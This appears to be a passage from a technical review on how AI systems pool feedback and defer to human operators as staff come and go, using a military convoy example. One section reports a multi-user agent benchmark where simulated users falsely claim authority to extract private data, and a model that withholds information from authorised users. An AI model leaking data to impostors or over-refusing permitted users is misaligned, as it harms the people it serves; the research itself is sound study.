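Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. The main argument from this field on role-based disagreement is that every such rule gives some interests more influence than others, so choosing a rule is partly a moral or political decision.

Suppose three officers each gain 1 point if the convoy takes Route A rather than Route B, and two officers, who speak for the drivers, each lose 4. A majority vote gives Route A, but summing the gains and losses gives Route B, because the total for A is 3 − 8 = −5. If the two officers would lose only half a point each, both rules give Route A, but a rule that protects whoever is worst off still gives Route B. More data about the officers' reliability can't settle which rule is right.

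Training a system on pooled answers settles this choice even if nobody has discussed it. An operator who answers three times as often as another has roughly three times the influence, and one who is absent has none. This may be acceptable for questions of fact, since an absent operator adds no new evidence, but it is much worse for questions of interests. If the two officers who speak for the drivers lose contact, all three rules in the example will favour Route A, although the drivers are in as much danger as before. The system should therefore record whose interests each officer represents and keep counting those interests after the officer has gone.

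The most practical objection to building a system around social choice is that many disagreements are about facts. Whether the bridge can carry a loaded truck doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and giving equal influence to a mistaken belief could kill the drivers. Coyne responds by separating questions of fact from questions of priority. The staff would first estimate the delay and danger of each route, and then whoever has the authority would decide how much delay to accept to reduce the danger.

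The theory also doesn't specify which rule to choose. Suppose three officers rank three routes in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the route. Somebody has to pick the rule first, and Coyne accepts that deciding how to weigh conflicting values raises the same three-way question again.

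Spreading a decision over many people can also leave nobody answerable for it. Coyne counts this as a reason to let designers keep control in some cases. The argument is even stronger in a headquarters, where the commander answers for the result. Social choice is probably most useful there as a check on what the commander sees. It can show, for example, that a narrow majority favours Route A while a minority faces a serious loss, but the commander still decides.

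### More than one acceptable answer

Asking operators to pick a single best option can hide that they would accept others. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 people in Malaysia and 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three possible answers as acceptable or not. In the paper's opening example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

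For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. A system that keeps only the winner would discard the other acceptable answers. Counting only wins also exaggerates the difference between positions. The answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in position C only 14, but a majority accepted A's answers on 79 prompts and C's on 73.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of deep cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure therefore mainly shows that participants were willing to accept many answers. Evidence that they had coherent and different reasons for accepting them has to come from their written explanations.

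It is still useful to ask a staff which options they would accept. Suppose three officers prefer Route A and two prefer Route B. If all five would accept B but only three would accept A, the commander may well want to choose B. A vote for the best route wouldn't show that everyone would accept B. Knowing which routes people would accept also helps later, if a bridge closes and the officers who rejected the alternatives can't be reached.

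### Answers that may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that before deciding how to combine people's preferences, a system should check that their answers express preferences at all. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once on a scale of about 100 points. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical material ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14.

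In PluriHarms, a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons on these pairs. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. For 18.6% of requests, leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the new verdicts may not be better. High scores and consistency may go together partly because someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. Removing people from a small panel also changes some majorities by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet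 knows whether filtering raters this way improves reward models.

They also consider the objection that better statistical models could treat the inconsistency as noise. They respond that different causes need different remedies. A system should discount an answer that reflects no preference, but an answer that depends on the question's wording calls for a better question.

Repeating questions works even when the staff has shrunk to one person. Estimating reliability from agreement takes at least three operators, but a system can ask a lone watch officer the same question twice in different words. It should give the answers less weight if they conflict. Even if they match, the officer may be consistently wrong or may understand "safe" differently from the system's designers.

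Rank and background are unlikely to substitute for this check. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were.

### Topic weights, vetoes and command

A system for a mixed staff probably needs several rules. The simplest is to give each operator a separate weight for each topic, so that the engineer's feedback counts for more on bridges than on enemy movements.

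When the engineer leaves and the two watch officers both say the bridge is safe, the system should report their 69% chance of being right and mention that no engineer has answered. It must not rescale the remaining weights, which would show 100% support for the officers' answer.

A veto works differently from a large weight. If a headquarters gives its legal officer a veto, the officer can remove a plan from the list by objecting to it, but can't force anyone to choose a plan by approving it. The organisation has to decide in advance what the officer's silence means.

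Suppose 50 of every 1,000 plans are unlawful, and the legal officer spots 90% of these and never objects to a lawful plan. When the officer is always available, 5 unlawful plans get through. If the officer is unavailable 20% of the time and silence counts as consent, 14 get through. If silence counts as an objection, only 4 get through, but 190 lawful plans are also blocked. Which rule is better depends on how harmful unlawful plans are compared with delays.

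A deputy can reduce both problems, but only if they have the right knowledge. The next most senior person may have no legal training, so a veto should pass to a qualified deputy instead. If there isn't one, the system needs a fallback action for the empty role.

Under the third rule, the commander decides after hearing advice. The system treats the staff's answers as evidence, pools them and shows the commander any objections. If an adviser leaves, the commander has the same right to decide but less evidence.

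If the commander leaves, authority passes immediately under the U.S. Army's rule of succession. A logistics officer who takes over can choose the route, but the system should still weight that officer's factual judgements by a reliability of 0.7, because taking command doesn't make the officer better at judging bridges.

The system may also have learned from months of feedback that the old commander would accept a two-hour delay to avoid a moderate risk of ambush. In Coyne's terms, its reward model is an extension of someone who is no longer in charge. The successor may want a different balance between delay and risk, so the system should show the old setting and ask the successor to confirm or change it. If there is no time to ask, it should at least show whose preference its recommendation reflects.

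### One assistant, several users

Language-model assistants now face a version of this problem in ordinary workplaces. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes each participant's authority by listing the operations and binding decisions open to them, the resources these cover and any approvals required. Participants with the same powers form a class, and its members can change without altering the overall arrangement. A headquarters could describe its posts this way and then update only who fills each one.

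*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on assistants built for one user. It identifies three questions for an assistant that acts on people's behalf: whom it represents, whether an instruction or approval is valid for that person, and whether the action stays within what the person authorised. It finds existing controls for these questions, but lists conflicts between several people with authority as future work.

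Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, measured how well 26 language models serve several users at once. They describe the ideal assistant mathematically as one that chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of benefits to its users, using weights set by someone outside the system. Two firm rules limit its choices. It may not satisfy a junior user at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one, or reveal private information to anyone without permission.

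In the first test, simulated users of different rank gave a model conflicting instructions, and the model had to decide which to follow and carry them out. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models at selecting the right instructions, carried them out correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% of the time when they disagreed.

In the second test, the model had to protect confidential information while some users without permission tried to persuade it to share that information. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on helping users who had permission. An assistant that behaves like GPT-5.6 Sol could withhold information from officers who need it, which is most harmful when few officers are left.

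In the third test, models had to arrange a meeting. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time, and its success rate fell from 85.2% to 75.0% when users revealed their availability bit by bit. Weaker models sometimes settled on a time before asking everyone. This failure resembles the hidden-profile problem, because the models could have got the missing information by asking.

These tests used invented users and organisations, and none removed a user with special authority partway through. Yang and colleagues warn that they used a fixed ranking of users only for testing and do not recommend it. They argue that authority should come from explicit rules that people can inspect, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

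The privacy test points to a danger during succession. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested put everybody's messages into a single stream with names attached, and some simulated attackers falsely claimed to have authorisation. An impostor could write "the commander is out of contact and I am in charge" just as a legitimate officer would, and the assistant can't distinguish them from the words alone. It has to check a record outside the conversation that shows who holds each post and who is next in line. That record has to be available even when the headquarters has lost most of its communications.

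## How can a system choose whom to ask as people come and go?

Even when a system knows who holds each post and who is available, it has to decide whether to ask anyone, and whom. Reward-learning methods choose a teacher based on what the answer will add to training. During an operation, the system needs a good answer to the current case, and different people may be available for the next one.

### Answering a case or passing it on

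Learning to defer trains a model that can answer cases, together with a rule that decides, case by case, whether to use the model's answer or pass the case to a particular operator. The system pays for whoever ends up answering:

- If it answers by itself, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer.
- If it passes the case to an operator, the loss is 1 or 0 for that person's answer, plus a consultation cost for taking up their time.

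The best rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the system's own model gives Route A a 75% chance of being the better route, so answering alone has an expected loss of 0.25. The engineer is right 80% of the time. If consulting the engineer adds 0.02 to the expected loss, asking has a total of 0.22 and the system should ask. If it adds 0.10, the total is 0.30 and the system should answer alone. If the engineer is away, the next choice is the logistics officer, who is right 70% of the time. Even if consulting the officer adds only 0.02, the total is 0.32, so the system should still answer alone.

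The system replaces its own answer with the chosen operator's rather than weighing several answers against one another. For the convoy staff, asking the intelligence officer alone is only about one percentage point less accurate than taking a weighted vote of all five, and it leaves four people free for other work.

### How extra operators can weaken the system

In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that with the usual training method, the system's own model became less accurate as they added operators, and often the whole system did too. A perfect deferral rule would never do worse with a larger staff, because it could always ignore the newcomers.

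The cause lies in how the method trains. Simply counting mistakes gives a learning algorithm no sense of which small change would help, so the method uses a smoother substitute. The system gives a score to every possible answer and to every operator, and it acts on the highest. Each training example raises the score of the right answer and the score of every operator who answered correctly. In the most common version the scores are shares of a fixed total, so operators' shares grow at the expense of the answers' shares. With P(y) as the probability that answer y is right, and the sum running over the operators' accuracies on that case, training steers the share of answer y towards

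P(y) / (1 + sum of accuracies).

Suppose the information in a case gives Route A a 70% chance and Route B 30%. With the engineer as the only operator, the two routes' shares are 0.7/1.8 and 0.3/1.8, or 39% and 17%. With all five officers, the accuracies add up to 3.6 and the shares fall to 15% and 7%. Route A still ranks first, and the system would learn this with unlimited data. But the gap between the routes shrinks from 22 percentage points to 9, so the system is more likely to confuse them when it has limited examples.

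The proposed fix is called PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"). For each training example, the system looks only at the operators who answered correctly and raises the score of the one it already scores highest. The operators' total is then the probability that at least one of them is right, which can't exceed 1. For the five officers, this total is 0.999 if their errors are independent. The routes' shares become 35% and 15%, which restores most of the lost gap between them.

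Liu and colleagues reject a simpler fix, which would consider only the highest-scoring operator, right or wrong, because a tiny change in scores could switch the choice from an operator who was right to one who was wrong. The loss would then jump, and training by small steps works badly when that happens.

The table gives the whole system's error rate in percent. In the dog-breed test, the operators were simulated specialists. MiceBone and Chaoyang are image collections with answers from human annotators.

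| Test | Number of operators | Standard training | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 |
| Dog breeds | 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Chaoyang | 8 | 3.35 | 2.04 |

With standard training, adding operators raised the error in all three tests. With PiCCE, adding operators lowered the error in two of them and raised it by less on Chaoyang. A second version of the standard method, which scores each option separately, did much worse on the dog breeds, where its error rose from 46% with four operators to 67% with twenty.

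The proof that PiCCE finds the best operator assumes that the most accurate operator also adds the most to the chance that somebody is right, whoever else is in the group. This assumption can fail when people share sources. If the intelligence officer is right in nearly the same cases as a colleague, a less accurate officer who reads different reports may add more. PiCCE may still find the best operator in such a group, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

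This weakness matters most when operators leave. A system trained with twenty people can rely on them when its own model is poor. Once they leave, it has only its own answers, which are worse than if it had trained with fewer operators. The experiments varied the number of operators between training runs but didn't remove any after training, so they don't measure how large this loss would be.

### Sleeping experts

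Standard deferral training also assumes that every operator is always available. In 1997, Freund and colleagues introduced a method that avoids this assumption by treating absent operators as "asleep". Each operator has a weight. The system either combines the answers of those who are awake in proportion to their weights, or follows one of them at random, with probability proportional to weight. When the right answer becomes known, the system cuts the weights of those who were wrong, then rescales the weights of everyone who was awake to restore their previous total.

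Take three operators with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is absent, the second makes a mistake, and the third is right.

| Step | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Halve the second operator's weight | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Rescale the two who were present to a total of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| The first operator returns | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

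Without the rescaling, the weights would add up to 0.85, and missing a question would raise the first operator's share of the influence from 50% to 59% on their return.

The method's guarantee compares the system with each operator separately, only on the questions for which that operator was available. If the engineer was available for 40 questions out of 100, the system's losses on those 40 can't greatly exceed the engineer's. With a suitably chosen penalty for mistakes, the excess per question shrinks as the number of such questions grows. For the other 60, the only guarantees come from comparisons with the operators who were available then. If those were just two watch officers, the system may do no better than a watch officer.

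The same technique can handle specialists, since the system can treat the engineer as asleep whenever a question has nothing to do with bridges. But the method has three drawbacks for a shrinking staff. It needs an answer from every operator who is awake. Someone who returns exhausted gets their old weight back. And when only one person is awake, the rescaling exactly cancels any penalty, so that person's weight stays the same even after ten mistakes in a row. At least the weight doesn't rise, as trust scores do in Guo and colleagues' method when one person answers alone.

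### Learning from one answer at a time

Asking everyone present defeats the purpose of saving people's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning-to-defer method that allows for changing availability and needs feedback only on the option the system chose. If the system answers by itself, it learns whether it was right. If it asks the engineer, it learns whether the engineer was right and what the question cost. In either case, it doesn't learn what the people it didn't ask would have answered.

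The input has two parts, a description of the case and the set of operators who are available. The options are the possible answers plus those operators. Each option has its own list of numbers, which the system multiplies by the features of the case and adds up to get a score. For every case, the system then follows these steps:

1. See the case and who is available.
2. Score the possible answers and the available operators, and subtract the average so that the scores add up to zero. This leaves their order unchanged and lets the same numbers work for any set of people.
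3. Usually take the highest-scoring option, but sometimes pick an option at random.
4. Observe the result and divide it by the probability of having chosen that option.
5. Adjust the numbers behind the options on offer by a small step, which gets smaller over time. If all the numbers together have grown past a fixed limit, shrink them.

Step 5 leaves an absent operator's score unchanged unless the numbers reach the limit, so the operator returns with much the same standing as before, as in the sleeping-experts method.

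Without the random choices in step 3, the system would never learn that an operator it had stopped asking was now the best one. Suppose the options are two routes and three officers, and the system picks at random 10% of the time. It therefore takes the top option with probability 0.92 and each of the others with probability 0.02. If it picks the engineer at random, dividing by 0.02 makes that one result count fifty times. This corrects on average for how rarely the system asks the engineer, but makes the estimates jumpy and learning slow.

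In the main proof, the share of random choices falls as the inverse cube root of the number of decisions, to 10% at the thousandth decision and 1% at the millionth. A headquarters that asked the system ten questions a day would still get one random choice in ten after a hundred days. In the example with two routes and three officers, two-fifths of those random choices would pick a route directly instead of an officer to ask. A commander wouldn't accept that for a real convoy. The system could restrict its random choices to people, but the proof doesn't cover that change.

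### What the guarantee assumes

Regret is the system's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed scoring rule in hindsight. That rule is subject to the same absences as the system, so being unable to reach someone doesn't in itself add to regret. Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of decisions. If T grows a thousandfold, the bound grows a hundredfold, so the bound on regret per decision falls to a tenth. Doubling the number of options, counting both answers and operators, multiplies the bound's main term by about 2.8.

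The cases, absences and changes in skill can follow any pattern, as long as it is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the system's choices. This assumption fails if an enemy jams whichever officer the system has come to rely on, or if an engineer tires because the system keeps asking. The relation between a case's description and the right answer must also stay the same throughout.

A harder condition is that a single set of numbers must do as well on every case, by the measure used in training, as the best set chosen for that case alone. If the engineer's skill changes, a fixed set can do this only if the description of the case includes something that tracks the change, such as the hours since the engineer last slept.

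A faster rate, √T, also applies when one option holds nearly all of the total score. This condition is very narrow, because the probabilities of the possible answers always add 1 to the total and each available operator adds 1 minus the expected cost of asking them. One option can dominate only if one answer is almost certain and every available operator adds almost nothing, in which case there is no reason to defer to anyone. Dang and colleagues present the condition as theoretical and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

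### Tests on news stories and photographs

The Reuters test used 100,000 news stories, each on one of four topics. The three simulated operators each began by answering perfectly on two topics and guessing on the other two. In the hardest version, the topics each operator knew changed gradually, and each operator's chance of being available started at 70% and then varied. The system sent different stories to different operators, the operators it chose were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose over the run.

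The simulation redrew each operator's availability for every story. With a 70% chance of being available, an absent operator usually returned within a story or two, unlike an officer who leaves for a week. In a separate test on artificial data, accuracy was slightly lower with changing availability than with a fixed staff. The Reuters runs also differed from the proof in their rule for step sizes and their schedule for random choices. Half of the first 400 choices were random, as were about 6% of all choices.

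Only the CIFAR10H test, which uses small photographs of ten kinds of object, includes human answers, and its operators were partly artificial. The researchers pooled many people's labels into three groups and treated each group as one operator, who answered with a random label from the group. They then added errors outside each operator's assigned categories, which lowered average accuracy to about 44%. All three operators were available throughout, so no test combined human answers with changing availability.

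The system was right on 65.2% of the photographs. A simpler rule, which used the model's answer when the model was at least 50% confident and otherwise asked a random operator, was right on 61.5%. The system also had a lower average loss, 0.395 against 0.413. But it sent about 95% of the photographs to operators, while the simpler rule sent 55%. The penalty of 0.05 per question did little to reduce the number of questions, and a small staff could not answer so many.

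### An operator the system has never met

A system that relies on a score for each operator has no score for someone who has just arrived. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, point out that a standard system would need retraining whenever one doctor went off duty and another took over. They train a system on many operators so that it can adapt to a new one from a small "context set" of questions, the correct answers and the newcomer's answers. They suggest that a radiologist could create this set by diagnosing a few old cases before a shift.

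The simpler of the two methods starts with a rule for the average operator and adjusts it with a few training steps on the newcomer's answers. The other uses a network to turn all of those answers into a summary of the person, which the deferral rule uses along with the case. The network can also give more weight to past answers on similar cases. If a new engineer has answered forty old questions, eight of them about bridges, those eight should count most for a new bridge question. Shrinkage, by contrast, would adjust only the newcomer's overall reliability, or at best one figure per topic.

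A small simulation used three kinds of operator, who were right 1%, 80% or 95% of the time. A rule designed for the average operator handed over the same cases whoever was present. The adaptive system never deferred to the worst operator, and it sent the best one every case from the group on which its own model did no better than chance.

Larger tests covered everyday objects, traffic signs and skin lesions, with context sets of 50 to 140 images. The operators were again all simulated, each always right on one or a few categories and with a fixed chance of being right on the rest. The system trained on ten operators. For testing, Tailor and colleagues replaced five of them with newcomers and made one operator available at a time. Adapting to the individual helped most when operators had different strengths, and helped less the more alike they were. Focusing on similar past cases helped further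 when a person knew some kinds of object within a category but not others, as an engineer might know steel bridges but not stone arches.

If the newcomer had no context set, the system answered nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, but its safety depends on how good the system's own answers are. Where its model is little better than chance, a replacement engineer of unknown skill is still likely to be more accurate. Using the rule for the average operator, which they also suggest, makes more sense in those cases. The method also assumes that newcomers resemble the people it was trained on. This may well hold for army engineers with the same training, but it is less certain for a local civilian who offers to help.

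### Operators whose skill changes

Even a familiar operator's performance may change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. Their specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule change with time. One version learns a separate rule for each step of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which has a running memory that is updated according to whether the operator's last observed answer was right. This result is available only for cases the system passed to the operator, so for other cases the network keeps the last known result.

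In the first test, a single operator's accuracy followed that of one of three real annotators from CIFAR10H over a 50-step session. The middle columns of the table show the system's accuracy, where the drift-aware versions use the recurrent network. The last column shows the percentage-point gain over standard deferral when the researchers replayed the annotator's 200 real answers instead of simulating them.

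| Annotator | Standard deferral | Drift-aware | Drift-aware, no feedback | Gain on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 3.8 |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% | 1.8 |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0.8 |

The first two gains on real answers are statistically clear, with 95% intervals of 1.7 to 6.0 points and 0.5 to 3.3 points. The third is too small to distinguish from chance. But the researchers built each annotator's accuracy curve from the same session they later replayed. The system had therefore already learned when that person's accuracy would fall in that session, which is easier than predicting when it would fall on another day.

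The column without feedback supports this reading. Most of the gain came from knowing the time pattern, and watching the operator's results added at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, adding 0.58 points for the first annotator in the largest such test. Such drops are common in a command post, but even in these tests the measured benefit was modest.

Two further tests used simulated operators. In the chest X-ray test, the researchers took a pattern of fatigue over a working week from a study of radiology residents and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.792 to 0.836. In the test on abusive posts, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Every test had only one operator. Mou and colleagues expect the method to extend to several, each with a separate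 memory, but haven't tested this.

When the system estimates that someone is tired, it handles more cases itself. It then stops getting answers from that person, so it may not detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending that person an occasional case, which has little downside if the case is easy to check.

### Keeping estimates current during an absence

The drift-aware method learns about an operator only from that operator's own answers. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also learns about absent operators from those who remain. It applies to numerical forecasts, such as a convoy's travel time. It assumes that the forecasts are driven by hidden conditions, some shared by everyone, such as bad weather, and others specific to one forecaster. The system can also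 switch between regimes, such as quiet and busy periods, in which these conditions behave differently.

The system first learns these relationships from an archive in which everyone available made forecasts and the outcomes are known. After that, it sees the outcome each time but only the forecast of the person it asked. If two people's forecasts tend to move together, one person's forecast changes what the system expects from the other:

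new expectation = old expectation + (covariance / variance of the observed forecast) × surprise.

Suppose the engineer is away, and the logistics officer's estimate is 2 hours longer than the system expected. Each officer's estimate has a variance of 4 and the covariance between them is 2, so their correlation is 0.5. The system raises its prediction of the engineer's estimate by (2/4) × 2 = 1 hour, and the variance of the engineer's estimate falls from 4 to 3. The system uses this prediction to decide whether the engineer would be worth asking later, but doesn't count it as the engineer's answer.

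The system moves its estimate for an absent forecaster forward at every decision, whereas Simpson's method for tracking changing operators waits until the person answers again. Moving the estimate at every decision is better suited to someone who returns after a long absence, although the steps still count decisions, not hours. For each available forecaster, the system predicts the squared error and adds the fee for asking. It then picks the option with the lowest total, with no random choices. The proof that this works requires accurate candidate models and an archive or live results that can be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. Under those conditions, regret can grow as slowly as √T.

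The "operators" in the tests were four simple statistical forecasting programs. On three datasets, the method had a better average score (lower is better) than eight competing methods. The gain was 9.6% on the Jena data and between 1% and 2% on the Delhi and Melbourne data. When the researchers withdrew three of the forecasters in turn, the method scored 2.906 on the Jena data if it kept its beliefs up to date, and 2.915 if it reset them when a forecaster returned. The difference was 0.3% overall, but larger just after a forecaster came back. The best competing method scored 3.089.

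These tests show that the calculations still work when forecasters leave and return. They are weak evidence about people, who, unlike programs, can rest, worry or learn new things while they are away. A staff would also need an archive in which several officers had forecast the same events.

### When attention runs short

When few people are available, asking one question can leave less time for the next. If six questions arrive in an hour and the engineer has time for two, the system has to choose which two to ask. Most deferral methods don't account for this because they treat each case separately.

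Adjusting the consultation cost can keep the number of questions within the time people have. Suppose that asking an engineer would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 on the six questions. If two engineers can take two questions each, a cost of 0.08 selects the four questions where asking helps most. If one engineer leaves, the cost has to rise to about 0.18 to select the top two. Otherwise the system would send four questions to someone with time for two. In Montreuil and colleagues' test on the Jena data, the system asked in every round at no cost, in 61% of rounds at a cost of 0.8 and in none at 6.4.

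If questions take different amounts of time, the system should compare the gain per minute. A gain of 0.30 that takes twenty minutes is worth less than five gains of 0.10 that take four minutes each. The system should also weigh the stakes, since a small gain on a convoy's route may deserve more of the engineer's time than a large gain on a parking plan. Because the questions don't all arrive together, the system has to forecast later ones to set the minimum gain per minute, adjusted for stakes, that justifies asking the engineer.

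Answering questions can also tire the operator. Suppose the engineer is right 90% of the time for the first four questions of a shift and 70% after that. The shift starts with four easy questions, which the system could answer with 85% accuracy by itself, followed by four hard ones, which it could answer with 60% accuracy. A rule that judges each question separately sends all eight to the engineer, who is more accurate than the system on every one, and gets 6.4 right on average. If the system answers the easy questions itself and saves the engineer for the hard ones, the average rises to 7.0.

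Learning to do this means predicting how today's questions will affect later answers. Mou and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that models how an operator's accuracy changes with the work done so far, improving at first as the person settles in and then declining with fatigue. The method trains the deferral rule by reinforcement learning, while keeping the division of cases between the system and the person within a budget. This fits a lone operator better than assuming fixed accuracy, but the system would need an estimate of how quickly that person tires.

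A similar shortage arises when one person supervises several robots. Suppose each robot works alone for 12 minutes on average and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While the operator helps one, four others can be working, so the operator can serve at most 12/3 + 1 = 5 robots. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. If each switch between robots takes an extra minute, the fan-out falls to 12/4 + 1 = 4.

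In practice, the robots don't need help at regular intervals. If the working and helping times vary randomly around these averages, an average of about 3.2 out of five robots are working, 0.8 are getting help and 1.0 are waiting. Two operators with five robots each would therefore keep about 6.4 robots working. If one operator leaves and the other takes over all ten, about 4.0 are working, only 0.8 more than that operator kept working with five, while one is getting help and five are waiting.

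The order in which the operator helps the robots then matters, because a robot blocking the convoy's road needs help sooner than one that has stopped in a safe place. A first-come, first-served queue would waste the operator's time. The system could also park some of the ten robots as soon as the first operator leaves. Otherwise, it will be a matter of chance which five are standing still when the remaining operator needs them.

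## What can the system do when the expertise it needs is absent?

When a question about a bridge comes up and the engineer is away, the system can try to predict the engineer's answer or find a way to manage without it. A stand-in model makes the prediction from the engineer's past answers. The model costs little to run and is always available, but it can't inspect the bridge.

### Fitting a model to one person's answers

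The system fits a model to the engineer's past judgements and runs it on the new case as a stand-in for the engineer. If the engineer usually rejected old stone bridges for loaded trucks, the model will probably predict a rejection for another such bridge.

One person's record is often too short to train a model on. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) avoids this problem by training a single model on many operators. Like Tailor and colleagues' adaptive method, the model takes a short record of one person's past answers and the correct ones. It then predicts whether that person would be right on a new case.

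If the model predicts that the person would be right, the system gives the correct answer. Otherwise, it picks a wrong one at random. This requires having the correct answer in advance, so the system can't replace an engineer in a live decision. It can still produce extra training data, which is what Ramgolam and colleagues wanted.

They tested the method on ten synthetic operators. The operators classified small photographs of ten kinds of object, and each was always right on eight kinds and always wrong on the other two. With 100 real answers from each operator, a deferral system trained on the filled-in answers was correct about 89% of the time, compared with 76.3% for its own classifier alone. But the synthetic operators were perfectly consistent about which kinds of object they knew, and real engineers seldom are. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent answers in the small starting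 set can do disproportionate harm.

A stand-in used live has to predict the engineer's answer, so it adds its own errors to the engineer's. Suppose the engineer is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and the stand-in matches the engineer 85% of the time, whether or not the engineer is right. The stand-in is then right with probability 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71, so its answers should get a log-odds weight of 0.90, compared with 1.39 for the engineer's.

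### Copies that take over from a trainer

In one experiment, learned copies of the human trainers took over partway through training. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (*GUIDE*, 2024) recruited 50 adults with no experience of the task to train agents in three video games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent at hide-and-seek.

Each person watched an agent for ten minutes and rated it continuously by moving a mouse. The agent learned from the sum of these ratings and the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the ratings from what the agent saw and did. The person then stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

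In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback. In bowling there was little difference. These results are good evidence that ten minutes of feedback helps, but weaker evidence that the copy helps. Zhang and colleagues checked the copy only by looking at its predictions on some new runs, and didn't compare the copy's effect with that of stopping the feedback or having a person continue for the full twenty minutes.

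Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the same 50 people's recordings and found that people rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. This may be because they rewarded exploring at first and later expected results. If someone rates the same move +0.6 early on and −0.2 later, a model trained to copy both ratings learns +0.2, which matches neither standard.

The system compares ratings only within five-second windows, on the assumption that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window has ten ratings, which gives 45 pairs. The system treats a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, and fits a separate reward model to each person's comparisons. Among the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, these models trained better agents than the original ones in all three games. Among all 50 people, the agents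 they trained were slightly worse at finding treasure than those trained by the original models.

Letting all 50 copies vote on each pair worked best. The share of votes became the training label, so a narrow majority counted for less than a large one. In both games where the researchers had a reward designed by experts, agents trained this way beat agents that learned from that reward. This is encouraging for a shrinking staff, because the copies can keep voting after everyone has left. But all 50 people were judging the same visible behaviour, and none had knowledge that the others lacked. Copies of an intelligence officer, a logistics officer and two watch officers wouldn't provide an engineer's expertise.

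### In the Moment: software that decides like a particular medic

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded a larger effort, the In the Moment programme, to make software decide as a particular person would. DARPA (2022) planned for the programme to last three and a half years and begin with medical triage in small units. Triage is suitable because experts often disagree about whom to treat first.

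The programme describes a medic by a few attributes instead of copying past answers case by case. One attribute, "merit focus", is how much someone ranks patients by their responsibility for what happened. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), an unadjusted model treats a thief first because the thief has the more serious injuries. A medic with a strong merit focus might treat the other patient first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios in which each choice shows a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. Researchers can set a language model to a target level and check whether it picks the matching choice.

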